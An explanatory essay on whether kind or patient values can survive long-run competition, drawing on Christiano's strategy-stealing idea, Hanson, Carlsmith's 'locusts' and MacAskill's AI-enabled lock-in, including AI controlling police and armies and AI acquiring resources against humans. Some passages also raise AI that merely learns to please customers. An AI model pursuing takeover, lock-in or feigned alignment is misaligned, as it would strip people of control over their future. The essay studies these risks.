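Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and her neighbour wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she starts making people happy today while he buys land, he will end up owning the places where her happy people could have lived. She does better to buy land too, and decide later what to build on it. Because both behave in much the same way while they compete, Christiano sees no reason for competition to favour the selfish one. It does favour people who can wait over people who want to spend now.

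Compound growth makes this a large advantage. Suppose people who care about the distant future hold 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year because they spend less, while everyone else's grows by 4%. They would hold 2.6% of all wealth after a century, about 55% after 500 years, and over 99% after 1,000 years, without converting or conquering anyone. Christiano expects something similar in politics, where some people use their influence to shape the next century's government and others use it to win this year's vote.

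Christiano then asks what these patient people would want. Their wishes for their own comfort matter less and less over such periods, which leaves their wishes about what the world should be like. He thinks these look roughly like the moral views people already profess, though he admits he mostly knows academics and intellectuals. He guesses that a bargain among everyone's long-term values would produce a future perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. This gives him another reason, besides his argument against moral advocacy, to worry more about disasters than about other people's values.

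The argument depends on people planning far ahead and having heirs who share their values. Christiano thinks both have been rare, and uses this to explain why evolution has produced so much selfishness. A vixen has cubs because of her drives, not because she has a view about how foxes should fare in a thousand years. Children copy their parents' values poorly. A charity that expands has to hire from the general public, whose outlook slowly replaces the founder's.

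The patient group gains much less if its values are copied imperfectly. In the example, its wealth grows about 27% more than other people's in each 25-year generation. If heirs who don't share its outlook inherit just over a fifth of the fortune each time, the group's share of total wealth doesn't grow. If they inherit 15%, the share of children the Amish lose, the group gains at first. But the money it loses adds to other people's wealth, and the group's share levels off at about 30%.

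One reader asked Christiano whether people would learn to make reliable heirs before further evolution had changed what they wanted, and suggested that agents who guard their values might be too inefficient to survive. For example, a shipping company that makes every new manager study the founder's principles for a year may lose to one that hires whoever can start immediately. Christiano replied that a rival unable to think about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won early by killing everyone else. He agreed that values could change in important ways while machines were taking over from people, but thought we would probably cope, putting the chance between 50% and 90%.

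Patient people can also have terrible values. A researcher on a 2024 fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out that religious and political fanatics care about the distant future too, and built a model in which they compete with kinder planners. Adding fanatics to the example above has the same effect. They start with a fifth of the planners' wealth, but their wealth grows by 5.5% a year.

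| Year | Kind planners (5%) | Fanatics (5.5%) | Everyone else (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 200 | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| 500 | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% | Under 0.1% |

The planners' share rises for more than four centuries, and they might reasonably believe that they will prevail, but their share never gets much above a quarter. The researcher says nobody can be confident that fanatics won't grow faster, but doesn't predict that they will. Fanatics recruit well when people are frightened. They also hesitate less, whereas a kind planner who knows she might be wrong about ethics has reasons to avoid drastic and irreversible acts. Even a politician who cares only about the next election may shape the distant future by rewriting a constitution to stay in office.

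Christiano has good reason to expect long-term values to gain on short-term ones, but much weaker reason to expect kind values to outcompete unkind ones.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In 2019, Christiano generalised the idea behind his argument into what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Christiano's version holds that whatever one group does to gain influence, another group of similar size can do too. If a sect grows by buying cheap farmland and lending to its members without interest, the teacher's friends can do the same.

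He imagined a world in which an AI that wants only paperclips controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. If the people form 99 groups, each as capable as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI does. People would keep 99% of the future, and they wouldn't have to know yet what they wanted to do with it.

Christiano treats the assumption as a rough approximation to start from, and lists eleven ways it could fail. Some strategies depend on size, so a majority can copy a minority but not the other way round. Others depend on a simple message, since people may be easier to convert to a slogan than to a subtle view. People also spend most of their money on living. If an AI spends everything on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth, the AI's share could grow from 1% to nearly 10%.

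Caring about the world can be a handicap, as a game devised by one critic illustrates. Two states, A and B, compete to lead the world. A values leading at 3, B leading at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values leading at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first, and can attack, wait or give up. An attack gives the attacker a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A waits, B has the same choices, and if both wait, each has an even chance of leading.

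B would attack, because attacking is worth 1.8 to it and waiting only 1.5. A can predict this, so waiting is worth 1.2 to A, while attacking is worth 1.8 and giving up is worth 2. A therefore gives up at once. There is no war and nothing is wasted, but A, which minded ruin more, loses everything. A couldn't copy B's strategy, since the threat worked only because B didn't care what else happened.

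Hanson thinks that even values copied perfectly from one generation to the next would lose out in the end. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will simply know that they value having more descendants. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of having more descendants helps civilisation today but leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges. He calls his prediction one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

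He and Christiano disagree about what happens when the saving stops. Christiano's patient investor accumulates wealth to spend it on something else one day. If the planners in the first example began spending 1% of their fortune each year on concert halls, it would grow at just under 4%, and they would lose their advantage. That does no harm if competition has ended, perhaps because everyone can defend what they own. If it hasn't ended, a rival who puts the same 1% into further growth will overtake them.

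Hanson thinks the only way to end the contest is to stop evolution itself. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks such a civilisation would risk slowly decaying while it held on to its old values. He later added that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them pursuing descendants might happen to serve other values too, but he doubted that anyone could keep such an outcome in place for long.

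### What Carlsmith thinks is left of the problem

In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness, such as pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, can compete. He wanted to separate the versions of the worry that it can't into those people could fix and those they couldn't.

| Why good values might lose | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| People work less well than machines | AI does every job more cheaply | Machines that work for human values |
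| Good aims are harder to give to an AI | Clicks are easier to measure than a good life | Better technical research |
| Rivals waste what they all want | An arms race | Agreements between the rivals |
| Some rivals have an advantage that good people can't copy | A rival that wants only to grow | Restraining the rival |

Carlsmith thinks human workers will certainly lose to advanced machines, but human values could still survive. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the work serves what the parents care about even if the guard doesn't love the children. Machines could serve people in the same way, if somebody solved the technical problem of giving them the right aims.

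He is also fairly hopeful that waste can be avoided. Two powers that use up much of what they own in a race to settle a galaxy are in the same position as the two factions that spent their resources on promotion. Neither wants this, so they have a reason to make a treaty, and better technology might make treaties easier to verify.

A treaty to slow the race to expand wouldn't work on a rival that values expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such rivals "locusts". They want to grow and consume as fast as possible, and have no other use for resources. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted paperclips wouldn't do that, because it would need the galaxy's resources to make them. It could agree with an agent that values beauty to slow down, but neither has anything to offer a locust in exchange.

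Nothing like Carlsmith's locust exists today, but he thinks competition pushes in that direction. A firm founded to cure a disease, for example, needs growth to pay for the research. Managers who love growth for its own sake may outdo those who still think about the disease, and after a few decades the firm's managers may care only about growth. Carlsmith admits that he chose the locust as the worst case and that real competition may never produce one.

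He lists other handicaps. Good people may refuse to lie or use methods that cause great suffering. They have frail human bodies to protect. They may want to reflect before acting, and they care whether their successors share their values.

Some of these handicaps would remain however clever good people became. A person who won't torture forgoes whatever she could have gained by it, and anyone who wants people to go on existing has to use some resources to keep them alive. Good people could overcome other handicaps, such as slow reflection and weak slogans, by learning to think faster and speak more plainly. Goodness may also bring advantages that partly make up for the handicaps. For instance, others trade more readily with someone who keeps her word, and a rival with no scruples has to watch its own allies.

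An audience member made a similar point about markets, which reward people for giving others what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve customers in proportion to their money. If the richest customers were machines that wanted staples, the market would supply staples. He also warned that liberal societies have done well for only about a century, which is very little evidence about all the political systems people might invent.

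### The price of keeping such rivals out

If those who hold good values can't beat a locust or bargain with it, they would have to stop anyone from creating one, or stop it from growing. Carlsmith mentions limits on reproduction, technology, settling space and building weapons. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

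The controls might also fail. Enforcers would have to foresee new kinds of threats, and they could continue to compete among themselves. If the controls did work, they could lead to tyranny, or to a complacent order that keeps newcomers out. Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from rivals that value only growth. When someone observed that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do to markets, he accepted that his answer wasn't far from that.

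How much freedom to give up depends partly on how bad the locusts' world would be. Carlsmith thinks it could be very bad, or empty of anything that matters. But locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be highly intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness, and perhaps endless variety. He doesn't think we understand consciousness well enough to rely on this argument.

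The answer also depends on whether defence is easier than attack. One commenter put the chance of this at about 80% for conflict in space. Stars are so far apart that whoever reached one first could hold it by spending a small part of its resources on defence, unless an attacker spent far more. If good people lost nothing when defence was easier and everything when it wasn't, letting locusts grow unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. On those figures, a world government with a 30% chance of becoming a permanent and worthless tyranny would be worse than letting the locusts grow.

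Others in the discussion were less reassured, since the most efficient structures in space might be too big and slow to dodge an attack. The commenter who gave the 80% figure also thought it about 40% likely that someone could set off a collapse of empty space, which would destroy everything it reached. In that case, even a very small group could ruin the future for everyone, however well the others defended their stars. If the first to arrive at a star keeps it, those who stop to think before expanding will also lose stars to those who don't.

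Distance gives no such protection on Earth. Even if a border keeps out an army, children can still hear what people on the other side believe. For at least the next few centuries, competing values will be able to reach the teacher's pupils.

### Heirs that copy exactly

AI could fix the most important weakness in Christiano's argument, because a program can pass on its contents without error. If 85% of the people who hold a value keep it in each generation, and nobody returns to it, under 4% still hold it after 20 generations. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of being miscopied each generation would have a 99.9% chance of being unchanged after 1,000 generations.

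In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AI to make a constitution last. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and want to uphold it, store copies in many places, and give the AI control of the police and the army. As the AI learned and changed, its keepers could reload the original and ask it whether the newer version was still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has to interpret the American Constitution.

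The same technology could remove other causes of change. Rulers could live on as software instead of dying of old age, and MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army and the police with copies of himself. A regime could also design its citizens to love it, so that it would hardly need to spy on them. A believer could alter his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. MacAskill thinks even well-meaning people might do lasting harm by giving every new mind the moral opinions of their own time.

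A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. Suppose it can secure its power for ten years, and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. After ten such steps it would have lasted more than 10,000 years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks somebody may already be able to reach it, given how soon advanced AI could arrive. He expects events this century to settle about a third of our uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

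If defence is strong enough that whoever first settles a star can hold it forever, the initial distribution of stars will strongly influence everything afterwards. Good values would be safe from locusts, but bad values would also be safe from everybody else. MacAskill calculates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star in the galaxy and to other galaxies within reach.

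Hanson had already objected to this line of thought in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that something can be immortal without being stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep altering it, and it rots. Hanson doubted that any single power would take over the world and freeze its values. He was more afraid that the strong central bodies MacAskill might want to create, to limit competition and give people time to reflect, could cause the lock-in MacAskill hoped to avoid.

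Firms and cities are a weak comparison because they change largely by replacing their people, which exact copying would end. Hanson's point about software is better, because a program from 1995 may be unchanged and still be useless now that the machines around it have changed. Exact copying can therefore preserve a value without preserving its power. An AI that keeps itself unchanged may fall behind, and one that rewrites itself to keep up has to check that each new version has the same values.

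Those checks could put an AI system at a large disadvantage. Suppose two systems start out equal, but one has an annual growth rate a percentage point lower because it checks its successors. After 500 years it holds less than 1% of what the two own. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives this kind of pressure at least a 30% chance of continuing indefinitely, which would keep everyone's values changing. Reckless expansion has sometimes helped a culture spread. Britain lost its American colonies, but far more people now speak English and sit on juries than would if it had founded only colonies it was sure of keeping.

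The same writer expects the pressure to vary with how many resources are unclaimed. While many are, whoever expands fastest does well, even if their offshoots' values drift. Once every resource has an owner, expanding quickly brings less benefit, and copying values carefully is a relatively small disadvantage. Values are therefore most likely to change during a rush into new territory or new technology and to persist after it ends.

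Exact copying would let the teacher give an AI a charter that guaranteed every child's right to question anything, and the AI might enforce it for a million years. But if no one could ever change the charter, children could question it but never act on their conclusions. MacAskill allows for values that include a procedure for their own revision. The teacher could copy such a procedure instead, if she cared more about the procedure than about its results.

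### Heirs that needn't share our values

It might not be a tragedy if AI heirs had different values. Hanson has argued that human values would change enormously over the coming centuries even without AI, so people who accept descendants with strange values should be slow to condemn AI for having them. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz informally paraphrases a debate in which Hanson suggests that most fear of AI may be fear of future change in general. Hanson also expects AI to inherit many of our values, because products sell better when they behave as customers think they should. He compares this to raising children, who learn to act as if they shared our values and eventually do.

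Others want to choose AI heirs on their merits. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* is part of a podcast series about which minds beyond humanity would deserve to steer the future. In it, Hanson says that a successor has to be able to last. A newsletter piece from Forethought argues that we should aim to hand most important decisions to AI eventually, and worry mainly about handing them to the wrong kind. We might choose systems that mirror human values with the inconsistencies removed, or systems that do philosophy carefully enough that they could move beyond what we now believe.

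The writer who expects competition to continue also favours building AI systems whose flourishing we would welcome for its own sake. A copy of a human brain running on a computer would qualify, and so might a system that kept only the features of a mammal's brain that make its life matter. The writer guesses that a future run by competing AI lineages that nobody had designed to flourish in this way would be about a tenth as good as one that humans controlled.

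The main reply is that AI may differ from us far more than our descendants would. People in every culture so far have had similar bodies and brains, and most have loved their children. An AI needn't share any of these traits. *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* objects that today's AI training methods are very different from raising a well-behaved person. A child who learns to act kindly already has much of what it takes to be kind, but an AI may learn to please customers without learning anything more.

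The same piece adds that earlier people never endorsed the changes Hanson describes. A farmer in 1500 would have been appalled by much of what his descendants believe. The fact that he couldn't prevent it doesn't show that he should have welcomed it, let alone that we should welcome something worse. Carlsmith draws almost the opposite lesson from Hanson's forecast. He says that if human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over it, with the dangers that brings.

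Christiano is fairly relaxed about human descendants' values changing, since our own values exist only because earlier generations gave way to us, and he thinks we should "pay it forward". He finds it much less clear when we should extend the same sympathy to AI. The teacher might reasonably agree with him. If her great-granddaughter argued her way to a different view of the family, she could regard the change as a result of inquiry. She would not have that reassurance if a machine held the same view because it made the machine easier to sell.

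### Which values can look after themselves

Competition most reliably protects values that help their holders win. It protects inquiry into how engines work, since a country that misunderstood engines would soon fall behind. It gives less protection to inquiry into whether the rulers deserve to rule. Such inquiry may expose mistakes that would otherwise ruin a country, but a ruler who suppresses it can keep the engineers and lose little for decades.

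Competition has also favoured equality for women, because countries that educate girls gain skilled workers and taxpayers. Some AI researchers think that states and markets have served people's interests mainly because they needed people. If machines did nearly all the work, a government would lose almost nothing by leaving girls unschooled. Equality would then depend on powerful people valuing it for its own sake and passing that value on to their heirs.

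A value that never gives its holders a competitive advantage can still last for centuries if it disadvantages them only a little, like the treasured custom that slightly slowed a group's growth. Kindness to animals might survive this way until the competition ended. If the competition ended because everyone had become able to defend what they held, kind people could keep their share and go on being kind. If one power had won instead, the animals' treatment would depend on what that power valued.
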